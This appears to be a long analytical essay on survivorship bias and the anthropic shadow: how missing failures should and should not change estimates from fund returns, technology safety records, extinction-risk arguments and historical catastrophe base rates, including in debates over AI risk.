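The same thing happens in Stambaugh's simulation. Over ten years, luck typically moves an asset's average return by 15/√10, or 4.7 points a year. Assets disappear if they lose more than 10% in total, which means an average return below about zero. This removes about 15% of the assets with a true mean of 5% and raises the average of the rest to 6.3%, but it removes none with a recorded average return of 5%.

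An investor knows a fund's record and wants to know its true mean, so the second average is the relevant one. The first average would be relevant to someone who knew the true mean and wanted to predict the record.

Investors still shouldn't take every record at face value. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, gives the example of a professor judging students whom a college admitted for their observed ability. Half the variation in observed ability comes from true ability and half from chance. If a student scores one point above the average for all high school students, the professor should estimate the student's true ability at half a point above that average. This reduction allows for luck and would be the same if the college had admitted everyone.

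The starting distribution has to be roughly right. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 effects, most of them close to zero, and picked out the 932 with the most striking measurements. His 95% intervals contained the true value for 95% of the selected cases when he used the distribution that had generated the effects, but for only 65% when he used a flat distribution, which assumes huge effects are as likely as small ones. Stambaugh could safely use a flat distribution because his simulated true means came from one.

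### Why survival adds no information

Baks, Metrick and Wachter, in *Should Investors Avoid All Actively Managed Mutual Funds?*, proved a general version of the result. By Bayes' rule,

P(quality | record, survival) = P(quality | record) × P(survival | record, quality) ÷ P(survival | record)

If companies decide whether to close a fund by looking only at its returns, then among funds with the same returns, hidden quality makes no difference to the chance of survival. Once we know a fund's returns, learning that it survived therefore doesn't change our estimate of its quality.

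This can look inconsistent with the conditional method that Amaya and colleagues tested, which divides the likelihood by the chance of survival. Baks and colleagues explain that survival also changes the prior, because good funds are more common among survivors than among all funds. The two changes cancel exactly. The conditional method makes only the first of them. (The philosopher Teruji Thomas has made a similar argument about human extinction.)

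Baks and colleagues assumed that one manager's skill is no evidence of another's, so they could study 1,437 funds still operating at the end of 1996 without correcting for the ones that had closed. They named two situations in which survivorship bias would return. The first is when a fund's own record leaves out its bad years. The second is when someone wants to know how common skill is among all managers, including those whose funds closed. The argument from the safe record of past technologies falls into the second situation because it depends on the rate of disaster among all technologies.

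The proof also fails if people act on something that isn't in the record. Engineers who privately doubt a design may drop it before it has an accident. Then a technology's continued use is some evidence that the people who know it best think it is safe, and the correction should make it look safer. But manufacturers may also hide a danger to keep a product on sale, as some asbestos companies did, and then its survival is much less reassuring.

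### When the missing cases matter

Stambaugh next simulated pairs of assets in which only the one with the higher ten-year return survived. The two assets' true mean returns were unrelated in one version and equal in the other.

| | Unrelated true means | Equal true means |
|---|---|---|
| Average record of survivors with a true mean of 5% | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| Average true mean of survivors with a record of 5% | 5.0% | 2.3% |

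The survivors' records have a sampling bias in both versions, but an investor needs to correct for it only when the true means are equal. If the means are unrelated, the losing asset's return is also unrelated to the survivor's true mean, so an investor who already knows the survivor's return learns nothing more from the fact that it was higher. If the means are equal, any difference between the two returns is due to luck, and the survivor's return is probably above its true mean. The higher of the two returns exceeds the common mean by 0.56 standard errors on average. With a standard error of 4.7 points, that is 2.7 points, so the investor should cut the survivor's 5% to 2.3%.

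In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) apply this contrast to product testing at Meta. A company that tests many different changes and launches those that do well can estimate the effect of each launched change without correcting for selection, provided it starts from a sensible distribution of effects. But it needs a correction if it tests a single change many times and looks only at the successful tests. In 167 experiments that Meta had repeated, pulling each result toward a typical value reduced the average error by about a fifth.

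Most real cases are related but not identical. Stambaugh uses the term "commonality" for how much learning about one case should change one's view of another. His rule is that unseen failures matter more as commonality increases.

He illustrated the rule with hedge funds. A fund's alpha is the part of its return that broad market factors don't explain, and investors often treat it as a measure of the manager's skill. In Stambaugh's hierarchical model, true alphas are scattered around a common average α₀, which is itself uncertain:

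αᵢ ~ N(α₀, σ²), α₀ ~ N(0, ψ²)

Here σ measures how much funds differ from one another, and ψ measures how unsure the investor is about the average. Commonality is high when ψ is large compared with σ. Stambaugh chose both numbers himself, but a hierarchical model can estimate commonality from data.

He imagined four surviving funds with measured alphas of 10%, 1%, 0% and −5% a year over ten years. Four other funds had closed, and the investor knew only that each had lost more than 5% in its first five years. The table gives the estimated true alpha of the best fund for an investor with no prior idea of the average.

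| How much true alphas differ (σ) | Ignoring the closed funds | Allowing for the closed funds |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.5% | −1.7% |
| 2 points | 2.4% | −0.6% |
| 5 points | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| 10 points | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| Without limit | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Allowing for the closed funds lowers the estimate by 3.2 points if all funds are equally good, and doesn't change it if there is no limit to how much funds can differ. The correction is larger when the survivors follow similar strategies, because their returns then contain less independent information about the average. The correction in the top row grows from 3.2 to 5.4 points if the parts of the survivors' returns that market factors don't explain have a correlation of 0.3.

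Stambaugh concludes that the usual estimates of survivorship bias are generally too large to subtract from one fund's record. These estimates are averages, so an investor who subtracts one from a single fund's return assumes that the fund is identical to every other, which is inconsistent with reading its record as evidence that it is special.

The correction can even raise a survivor's estimate. Suppose the investor is certain about the average alpha, so the closed funds cannot lower it, but thinks funds tend to have similar exposure to the stock market. With σ at 10 points, allowing for the closed funds raises the best fund's estimated alpha from 7.5% to 7.9%. The market rose over the period, so the closed funds probably did badly partly because they had little exposure to it. If funds have similar exposure, the survivors probably had slightly less than their returns suggested, and their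 managers deserve more of the credit. Similarly, if several forgotten aircraft crashed because of bad airfields, a plane that flew safely from those airfields was probably better designed than its record alone suggests.

These results depend on knowing how many funds closed and why. Stambaugh assumed both for simplicity, but historians of technology usually know neither.

### Failures that were partly bad luck

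Adding the missing failures back to the list creates a different problem. Linnainmaa (2010), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, showed that funds often close after bad luck, so the records of closed funds make them look worse than they were.

Suppose investors begin by assuming that a fund is average. After several poor years, its record is 4 points a year below average, but they know that some of this is bad luck and estimate that the manager's true skill is 2 points below. That is bad enough for them to leave, and the fund closes. Its record in the database stays at −4, although the best estimate was −2. If the fund had stayed open, its record would probably have moved closer to −2. Lucky funds do stay open, so their records have time to move toward their managers' true skill, and they don't offset the error in the closed funds' records.

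Linnainmaa compares this to families that keep having children until they have a boy. Half of all children are still girls. But half of the families have one boy and no girls, a quarter have one of each, an eighth have two girls and a boy, and so on, so the average share of girls per family is only 31%. The average is below half because small families, which had a boy early, count as much as large ones. Funds that closed early affect an average across funds in the same way.

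In Linnainmaa's 2010 draft, the average measured alpha was −0.71% a year, while the model's estimate of the true average was 0.05%. Two other ways of measuring alpha gave gaps of 0.83 and 0.85 points. The published estimates of the bias are smaller, at 0.43% a year by one method and 0.46% to 0.62% by another, according to *Reverse Survivorship Bias (Digest Summary)* (Larocco, 2013). The estimated number of very good managers changed much more. By the strictest measure in the draft, almost no funds had a true alpha above 2% a year, whereas the published *Reverse Survivorship Bias* (Linnainmaa, 2013) put the share at about 12%. The direction of the bias follows from the way funds close, but its size depends on the model.

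A technology that people drop after one accident may also look more dangerous than it was. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, carried passengers from 1976 without a fatal accident until July 2000, when one of the planes crashed near Paris, killing 113 people. Phillips (2000) wrote in the *Washington Post* that the crash had turned Concorde, statistically, from the safest plane on earth into the most dangerous. AirDisaster's *Accident Rates By Aircraft* gives its final record as one fatal event in about 80,000 flights, or 12.5 per million. The airlines retired it in 2003, so it never built up a longer record.

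One accident in 80,000 flights is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 70 per million flights. If operators withdrew every type of aircraft after its first fatal crash, and each type had a constant risk, the first crash would come sooner than the average wait for about 63% of types, leaving them with records worse than their true rates.

That doesn't show that Concorde was safe. In the years before the crash, its tires were damaged about 30 times as often as those of subsonic airliners, and the crash began when a tire hit debris on the runway. Withdrawing a product early can also be fully justified. According to *Rotavirus Vaccines*, the United States licensed the RotaShield vaccine in 1998, and an early sign that it could cause a dangerous bowel obstruction was confirmed within about a year. The manufacturer withdrew it, and researchers eventually estimated the risk at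 between 1 in 4,670 and 1 in 9,474 vaccinated infants. Earlier trials had shown signs of the problem but were too small to establish it.

Historians who add abandoned technologies to the list should be careful about averaging their accident rates, because a simple average gives a technology that lasted two years as much weight as one that lasted fifty. Dividing total accidents by total use avoids this problem, but it gives most weight to the technologies that people kept.

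### Using old technologies to judge a new one

Under Stambaugh's rule, unseen failures of other technologies are weak evidence about a technology that has a long record of its own, if its risks are unrelated to theirs. Someone deciding whether to board a modern airliner can use the accident record of airliners without adjusting it for the failure of airships.

A new technology has no record of its own, so any estimate from history has to come from other technologies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all new technologies are sound and have a 1% chance of a serious accident each year. The other half are flawed and have a 20% chance. People abandon a technology after its first serious accident. After twenty years, 82% of the sound ones are still in use but only 1% of the flawed ones, so almost 99% of the survivors are sound.

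| | Chance that it is sound | Chance of a serious accident next year |
|---|---|---|
| A technology with twenty clean years | 99% | 1.3% |
| A new technology | 50% | 10.5% |

The survivor's figures are correct and need no adjustment for the technologies that failed. But someone who judged the new technology by the survivors would underestimate its risk by a factor of eight. To estimate the risk correctly, they would have to know that half of new technologies are flawed, which they could not learn from a list of survivors.

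People who cite the safety of old technologies as evidence about AI have to assume that the risks of different technologies have something in common. If those risks were completely unrelated, the safety of turbojets would not be evidence about AI. But once they assume this, the failures missing from their list are also evidence.

A skeptic could answer that AI is more like turbojets than airships. For that answer to work, AI and turbojets must share a trait that people could have checked in advance, such as whether engineers can test the machine safely on the ground.

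In the example, only an accident removes a flawed technology, so a new one doesn't have the survivors' 1.3% risk until it has been through the dangerous years. If engineers instead find most flaws in testing, as Yann LeCun expects with AI, the survivors are a much fairer comparison.

The rule applies to critics too. Someone who thinks AI is unlike any earlier technology can reject the reassuring record of turbojets, but can't then use airships or thalidomide as evidence that AI is dangerous.

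How much commonality to assume is a matter of judgment. Stambaugh thought it reasonable to assume a fair amount among the stock markets of developed countries, which have similar economies and share investors, but thought there might be none in the skill of different fund managers. Technologies probably fall somewhere between. They share engineering methods, regulators and commercial pressures, so they plausibly have similar rates of careless mistakes. There is less reason to expect similar rates of the worst possible outcome, since that depends on what each technology can physically do.

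## Whether our own survival biases the record

A clean record across fifty dangerous technologies is strong evidence of low risk only if people can count their own survival as evidence. Some physicists and philosophers think they can't, because if humanity had died out, nobody would be left to observe it. They developed this argument about natural disasters such as supervolcanoes and asteroid impacts, which have a much longer record than technology does.

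### Why observers find a lucky past

Some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole, or a lump of exotic matter that turned everything it touched into more of itself. They also feared that it might set off vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Experts replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years.

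Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, warned that people who take comfort from the Earth's long survival have "a false sense of security". Every observer lives somewhere that has not been destroyed. If something sterilized a typical region of space every 10,000 years, almost all planets would be dead, but anyone able to ask about the risk would live on one of the few survivors.

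Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave the effect its name and a simple model. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could find in the record, because they would have left no observers. In the model, a huge volcanic eruption happens in some period, such as a million years, with probability P. If it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. Their example has P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, which would look like this on 200 planets:

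| | All planets | Planets where people survive |
|---|---|---|
| Eruption | 100 | 10 |
| No eruption | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 110 |

Half of the planets have an eruption, but only 10 of the 110 groups of survivors find one in their past. In general, the chance that survivors find an eruption is

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

which is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11, in the example. The true probability is 5.5 times as high.

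The gap grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and his co-authors concluded that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe out humanity. They criticized the safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, Europe's particle accelerator, for relying partly on the solar system's long survival.

They expected the shadow to affect estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and giant solar flares, where scientists base those estimates on traces found on Earth. It would hardly affect the risk estimate for a passing black hole, which astronomers can work out from the stars around us. As a possible illustration, they plotted the known impact craters by age and size and found no very large recent ones. Commenters on *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* were unimpressed because the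 pattern depends on two very large old craters.

### Limits on natural risk

Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that our own survival could not bias. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or exotic matter in 4.6 billion years, and people would still be here to notice if one had, unless its destruction had also caused ours. This check doesn't work for vacuum decay, because any sign of it would reach us at the same moment as the destruction.

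For vacuum decay they used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay were common, few regions of space would last long enough to produce late planets, and most observers would live on early ones. Let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time t, and τ the average time before a catastrophe strikes a given place. The chance that an observer's planet formed at time t is then proportional to

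f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

If planet-destroying disasters were frequent, we would be very unlikely to find ourselves on a planet that formed as late as Earth. From this, Tegmark and Bostrom ruled out an average time between disasters of less than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and less than 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. Since natural collisions would trigger such a disaster at least a thousand times as often as particle accelerators, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

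The physicist Adrian Kent (2005) objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the inference works only for catastrophes that prevent planets from forming as effectively as they destroy existing ones. Hostile robots colonizing the galaxy, another danger on Tegmark and Bostrom's list, would presumably prefer planets that already exist. Kent withdrew the paper two days later. In their extended version, dated the same day as the withdrawal, Tegmark and Bostrom thank him for spotting loopholes. They rely on the formation date mainly for vacuum decay, which also destroys the places where planets would have formed.

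Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, gave a fuller version of Ord's argument from humanity's 200,000 years of survival. If natural disasters cause extinction at a constant rate μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Surviving 200,000 years would be ten times less likely at a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year than at a rate close to zero, and a million times less likely at a rate of 1 in 14,000. They treated 1 in 87,000 as a likely upper limit and 1 in 14,000 as a nearly certain one. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, gives a likely limit of 1 in 870,000.

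They then allowed for the possibility that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing writing or science, before anyone could study the record. In their simplest model, this step happens by chance at a constant rate, and the limits rise by less than a factor of two however slow that rate is. If extinction were very likely, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually fast, and so would have a short history. For example, with a typical survival time of 1,000 years, a typical observer would find a history of only about 1,000 years, even if the step normally took a million.

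The result is very different if observers always take a fixed time to emerge, say 200,000 years. Every observer then looks back on at least 200,000 years of survival, and a past of exactly that length gives no information about the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors considered this implausible. Modern behavior such as making art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing evidently varied widely.

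They also checked their limits against species whose extinction would not have prevented ours. Mammals typically have at most about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Both figures are well within the limits. Most other great apes show no sign of a population collapse around the time of the Toba supereruption 74,000 years ago, which makes it less likely that humans survived it by luck.

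Like Ord's estimate, neither paper's limit covers nuclear weapons or engineered diseases.

### The volcano, the dog and the Martian

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that people shouldn't correct for the shadow at all. He starts from the principle that what someone should believe depends on the evidence they have. Whether they could easily have had different evidence doesn't matter in itself. (Robert Stambaugh's argument about surviving funds has a similar structure.)

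In one of his examples, a man called David seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because David would have found some centenarians even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten people at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence. No living centenarian can have had a fatal heart attack in either version, so this can't be what makes David's evidence worthless in the first.

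Thomas's main example, Supervolcano, extends the model of Ćirković and his co-authors to many generations. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack belongs to the nth generation, where n is large. He knows Q, and he learns from the rocks that eruptions have come before a fraction f of the generations, none of them fatal. Thomas says that Jack should conclude that P is close to f. He builds up to this through a series of cases:

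1. Jacob flips a coin n times to estimate P, its chance of landing heads, and a fraction f of the flips come up heads. The value of P that makes this result most likely is f, and the more flips there are, the more confident he can be that P is close to it.
2. Jacob's dog gets excited by portraits, and barks with probability 1 − q each time she sees heads. She never barks. There were fn heads, so the chance of silence was q^(fn), whatever the value of P. Once Jacob knows the number of heads, the silence therefore tells him nothing more about the coin.
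3. Jill lives on Mars, where nothing threatens her, and studies the history of Earth. She finds that eruptions occurred with frequency f and that none was fatal. Heads have become eruptions and barks have become extinctions, so she should reason like Jacob.
4. Jack lives on Earth, and has the same information as Jill about the history of both planets. He also knows that he is Jack, and she knows that she is Jill.

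A fatal eruption would have prevented Jack from existing but not Jill. Thomas sees no reason why this should lead them to different estimates. Given only the information they share, each of them can only be Jack or Jill, whatever the value of P, and it is natural to treat these possibilities as equally likely. Jack therefore learns nothing about volcanoes from finding out which one he is.

Someone might object that Jack didn't need to look, since he could be sure in advance that he would find no fatal eruptions. Thomas answers that Jack had to learn that he lives on Earth and that Earth has reached its nth generation. Before he learned that, he might have been Jill for all he knew.

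The argument still holds when every eruption is fatal. Jack then finds no eruptions and should conclude that P is close to zero, like someone who has seen a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row. The true value is probably a little above zero, as it is for the coin. Laplace's rule and the 95% bound already allow for a value above zero, so if Thomas is right, they apply to extinction without further correction.

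### Seeing too few eruptions and still getting the risk right

Ćirković and his co-authors are correct that survivors see too few eruptions. If the chance of an eruption in a given period (P) is 1/2 and the chance of surviving an eruption (Q) is 1/10, survivors should expect to find eruptions in about one period out of eleven. Thomas nevertheless says that survivors who find that rate should estimate P at about 1/11.

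An example shows how both can be true. Suppose P is 1/2 on 100,000 dangerous planets and 1/11 on 100,000 safer ones. Q is 1/10 on all of them, and eleven periods pass.

| | Dangerous planets (P = 1/2) | Safer planets (P = 1/11) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Still have life after eleven periods | 139 | 39,103 |
| Still have life and had exactly one eruption | 54 | 3,855 |

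Among the surviving planets, 39% of the dangerous ones have had exactly one eruption, compared with 10% of the safer ones. So for someone who already knows that their planet has survived, finding one eruption favors P = 1/2 by about 4 to 1. This is the effect that Ćirković and his co-authors noticed. But a safer planet is about 280 times as likely as a dangerous one to survive eleven periods. Combining the two gives odds of about 72 to 1 in favor of P = 1/11. Getting one head in eleven coin flips would favor a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance by exactly the same amount.

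Thomas compares the mistake to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor relies on a negative test and forgets that the patient was very likely to have the disease. Toby Crisford had already made the same point in *against anthropic shadow*, using a catastrophe that might change the color of the sky instead of killing anyone. People who had never seen the color change would have two opposing reasons to revise their estimate, which would cancel exactly.

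Thomas finds the same omission in the two papers on natural risk. When Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors allow for selection, they take it as given that humans became observers, and ask how much evidence the length of our past adds. But becoming observers required surviving, which is evidence of a low extinction rate. With that evidence included, the likelihood is e^(−μt) times a factor that doesn't depend on μ. So their original limits still hold, even if observers need a fixed 200,000 years to develop. For vacuum decay, the 95% limit improves from 2.5 billion years to about 4.5 billion.

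Will Howard raised a practical objection in a forum discussion that Rose (2024) opened under the paper's title. In his game, a player draws balls from a jar and dies if one is red. After an unknown number of rounds, a surviving player must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of death. Survivors have never seen a red ball, so they will think red balls are rare and draw again, even if one ball in five is red. Howard concluded that they would do better keeping their original estimate of how common red balls are.

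He withdrew the objection after simulating the game and finding that ordinary Bayesian reasoning gave the best strategy. After twenty rounds, 82% of players are still alive if one ball in a hundred is red, compared with about 1% if one in five is red. The survivors who underestimate the danger do make a bad choice, but survivors who are right to draw again far outnumber them.

### Reasoning from one's own existence

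The step from the dog to the Martian is the most disputable part of Thomas's argument, as he recognizes. A bark doesn't change how many people ever live, but a fatal eruption does, and philosophers disagree about what people can infer from the fact that they exist. Two rules dominate the debate:

- The self-sampling assumption tells people to reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers who actually exist. Philosophers call the group a reference class, though it consists of observers and not of past cases.
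- The self-indication assumption tells people to treat their own existence as evidence that many observers exist. A hypothesis with ten times as many observers starts with ten times the weight, other things being equal.

Suppose a world contains either 10 people or 100, with equal probability, and you learn that you are person number 7. A random person has a 1 in 10 chance of being number 7 in the small world and a 1 in 100 chance in the large one. Under self-sampling, the odds are therefore 10 to 1 that the world is small. Self-indication first makes the large world ten times as likely because it has ten times as many people, which brings the odds back to even.

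Self-sampling, applied to all of human history, leads to the Doomsday Argument. Roughly 60 billion people have been born so far, and it would be surprising to find ourselves among the first 60 billion if trillions more were to follow, so humanity will probably end fairly soon. Many people find this hard to believe and think they can avoid the conclusion by accepting self-indication, which gives more weight to populous universes. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) disputes that this extra weight cancels the argument, and puts the risk of global catastrophe above 0.2% a year.

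Self-indication also has a strange consequence, which Bostrom illustrated with a "presumptuous philosopher" who is almost certain that the universe contains a vast number of observers, and keeps betting on it even after experiments have produced evidence against it.

The volcano example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose now that all planets carry the same risk. The universe contains either 100,000 dangerous planets or 100,000 safer ones, and the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand. After each period, one generation lives on every surviving planet. All generations are the same size, and the eleventh is the last. Our planet has survived all eleven periods with one eruption, and either universe would contain people who observe exactly this.

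| Rule | What the evidence favors |
|---|---|
| Self-indication | P = 1/11, by 72 to 1 |
| Self-sampling from everyone who ever lives | P = 1/11, by 13 to 1 |
| Self-sampling only from people alive after the eleventh period | P = 1/2, by 4 to 1 |

The shadow appears in full only in the bottom row, where the group excludes everyone who lived earlier. Self-sampling from everyone gives weaker evidence of safety than self-indication, because it favors universes with fewer people, but it still clearly supports the lower risk.

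Participants in the discussion under Rose's post reached similar results with smaller examples. Trammell considered a single planet that lasts at most two years and whose yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. Someone alive in the second year should lower their probability that the risk is 1/2 from 50% to 36%, under either the self-sampling assumption (SSA) or the self-indication assumption. Lukas Finnveden showed that with two planets, this probability falls to 38.5% under self-sampling and 35.7% under self-indication. Trammell attributed the difference to the Doomsday Argument, since both assumptions still count survival as evidence of safety. Jessica Taylor makes a similar case in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*.

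Finnveden thought that choosing the narrow group in the bottom row would probably produce a real shadow, but called it a "pretty wild" choice that the 2010 paper had not argued for. Crisford also found that the shadow needs many inhabited worlds and a strange, hard-to-define group of observers. Choosing that group is like seeking out centenarians, because it takes for granted that someone is alive at this late stage and so discards their survival as evidence. Philosophers have no agreed rule that would exclude this choice, but it seems a weak basis for multiplying a risk estimate by 5.5.

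Thomas himself relies on neither assumption. He thinks that in normal situations people should match their beliefs to the known chances, and that cases where someone has no idea who or where they are are too bizarre to override this rule. Otherwise, Jacob would have to ask whether his coin flips might affect how many people are ever born before he could estimate the coin's bias. *Antropocentric Bias* gives some support to treating observers like anything else, since it argues that the reasoning behind self-sampling works just as well for colored balls.

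### What defenders of the shadow can still say

Alexey Turchin and two anonymous co-authors defend the anthropic shadow but think its direct effect is modest. They imagine a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core with a 50% chance of exploding and sterilizing the planet in any 100 million years. The Earth would have had about 1 chance in 35 trillion of avoiding an explosion for 4.5 billion years. But people who found themselves on such a planet could expect many millions of years more before one happened.

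They worry more about what they call "anthropic fragility". An overinflated balloon may stay intact for a while, but a slight touch can burst it. If the Earth has survived by luck, the climate could similarly be close to a tipping point that we haven't discovered because crossing it would have left no observers.

They accept the self-indication objection that safer planets would produce more observers, but reply that every habitable planet may share some minimum level of danger, just as life may be extremely unlikely to begin on any planet. This reply would defend the anthropic shadow if we had independent evidence that safer planets don't exist. On Thomas's reasoning, that evidence would have to be very strong, since surviving for 4.5 billion years counts against the exploding reactor by up to 35 trillion to 1.

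Their warning about the climate doesn't depend on the anthropic shadow, though. If people are adding carbon dioxide to the air in an unprecedented way, the climate's past stability offers limited reassurance, whether or not that stability was luck.

In the discussion, Scott Alexander asked why survival should be evidence that catastrophes are rare, since most planets cannot support life and nobody concludes from the Earth that planets in general are hospitable. Trammell replied that survival is evidence about the Earth and should not be extended to other planets. That fits the model's original purpose. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) used it to argue that the Earth's history cannot show how often catastrophes strike elsewhere in the galaxy. This conclusion is easier to defend than the later one about our own planet.

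In the same way, having survived nuclear weapons is evidence mainly about nuclear weapons.

### Disasters that leave witnesses

Even people who accept the shadow can use it only for events that would have left nobody to record them. The model of Ćirković and colleagues gives the size of the effect for disasters that are less than certain to end humanity. If P is 1%, survivors underestimate the frequency by these factors:

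| Chance that the disaster ends humanity | True frequency divided by the frequency survivors see |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1.001 |
| 1% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 9.9 |
| 100% | No limit |

The correction for our own survival is zero for thalidomide, asbestos or the *Hindenburg*, and tiny for most disasters on a much larger scale. The absence of a nuclear war since 1945 is real evidence about the risk of one, although the close calls also have to be counted. A popular version of the shadow argument holds that this absence proves nothing, since we could only have been born in a world that avoided nuclear war, but most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity. At that rate, the shadow would hide only a thousandth of nuclear wars.

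History contains no technology that killed a third of humanity. People who fear AI cannot explain this by the anthropic shadow, because the other two-thirds would remember such a disaster. Thomas shows at most that skeptics may take humanity's survival at face value, so they cannot use his argument to defend a list of technologies that leaves out airships and leaded petrol.

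## What near misses and smaller disasters add

People have recorded many disasters that killed a few percent of humanity, and many occasions when something much worse nearly happened. Forecasters use both to estimate the risk of events that nobody has seen. They work out how fast the frequency of smaller disasters falls as severity rises, and extend that trend to more severe ones. They also multiply the rate of near misses by the chance that one escalates.

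### Disasters that killed at least 1% of humanity

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labor, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% within a decade, and 11 of those happened after 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

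He found that frequency falls roughly in proportion to severity, so a disaster that kills 10% of humanity should be a tenth as common as one that kills 1%. That puts the chance of a disaster that kills 10% at 0.2% a year, or about 5% over the next 25 years.

The 0.2% figure is based on much less data than the 2% figure. The counts below come from the list of events in Steinhardt's earlier draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*.

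| Share of humanity killed | Events before 1500 | Events since 1500 | All events | Expected total if frequency falls in proportion to severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 6 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| At least 2% | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8.5 |
| At least 5% | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3.4 |
| At least 10% | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.7 |

The only two events above 10% are the Plague of Justinian, which began in 541, and the Black Death. The worst event since 1500 was the Second World War, at 3.1%. The rule fits the most severe events on the whole list fairly well, but severe disasters since 1500 have been rarer than it predicts.

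Steinhardt counts from 1500 because he thinks the older records are incomplete. Catastrophes seem to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, and this is true even of famines, which better farming should have made rarer. The six events before 1500 are spread over more than 1,700 years, so their recorded rate is about a sixth of the later one.

Chroniclers were probably more likely to leave out a regional famine than the Black Death. If so, the early record has too few moderate disasters relative to huge ones, which makes frequency seem to fall too slowly as severity rises. Adding the missing famines would then lower the estimated rate of 10% disasters. Counting those disasters directly gives two in about 2,250 years, or 0.09% a year, which is half of Steinhardt's figure, but with only two events the data fit either rate.

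The rate of disasters may also have changed. Steinhardt found no clear trend in his tests of the period between 1500 and 1900, but the period since about 1960 has been unusually calm. Among events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, he counts nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second. He hopes that better food production has made the decline in famines permanent, but is less confident that the decline in major wars will last.

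### Extending the trend to extinction

If the frequency of disasters fell in proportion to the share of people they killed, all the way to 100%, an event that killed everyone would happen about once in 5,000 years, or about 40 times in humanity's 200,000 years. The trend must therefore stop holding at some level of severity, at least for the kinds of disaster that people faced for most of that time.

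Small changes in the slope also greatly change estimates extrapolated that far. If frequency instead fell with the square of severity, disasters that kill 10% would happen once in 5,000 years and extinction once in 500,000. For smaller disasters, the original rule predicts that those killing at least 0.1% happen at a rate of 20% a year, but Steinhardt found 8%. He suggests that either people under-report smaller events or the true curve has a different shape.

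There are also physical reasons to expect the trend to break. A pathogen that kills most of its hosts has trouble finding new ones, and deaths in a famine leave more food for each survivor. These effects may make extinction much rarer than the trend implies. They might not apply to a new kind of weapon, so the trend could also understate the risk from something unprecedented.

Forecasters who use past wars to estimate the risk of human extinction get very different answers. In a reply to *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a forecaster who had made an earlier estimate admitted that it was too high, but thought the new one was far too low. The two disagreed partly about whether to measure the share of humanity killed in each war or in each year of war.

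Forecasts based on past accidents are more reliable when they don't extrapolate far beyond the accidents on record. *A civil super-Manhattan project in nuclear research* (2015) cites a statistical study of accidents at nuclear power facilities that estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. That forecast may be wrong, but it concerns accidents of a size that has already occurred.

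### How technology disappears into other categories

Steinhardt says that none of the many technologies people have developed has caused a catastrophe by his definition. He looked at lists of technological disasters and found death tolls far too small to qualify. He treats this record as a reason to lower the estimated risk from AI.

Much depends on how he labels events. He labels each one by the list it came from, so the two world wars count as wars, although armies fought them with artillery, aircraft and poison gas. The smallpox that devastated Mexico in 1520 counts as an epidemic, although it crossed the Atlantic on ships. A nuclear war would also count as a war. Under this scheme, a catastrophe can hardly count as caused by technology unless it was an accident.

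Relabeling the wars wouldn't settle the matter either. By Steinhardt's figures, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed 4.6% of humanity, a larger share than the Second World War, without industrial weapons. Technology is also partly responsible for the decline in famines. His remark fairly describes direct causes, but skeptics can't use it to rule out that technology makes wars deadlier.

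Steinhardt himself prefers to ask what past catastrophes have in common. He includes the extinctions of other species, such as the loss of about a third of mammal species between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, in which human hunters played a large part. He finds three main drivers:

- natural events that are regional or global from the start, such as changes in climate;
- self-replicating organisms that their victims have had no chance to adapt to, such as new diseases and invasive species;
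- coordinated groups of people who want resources, land or power.

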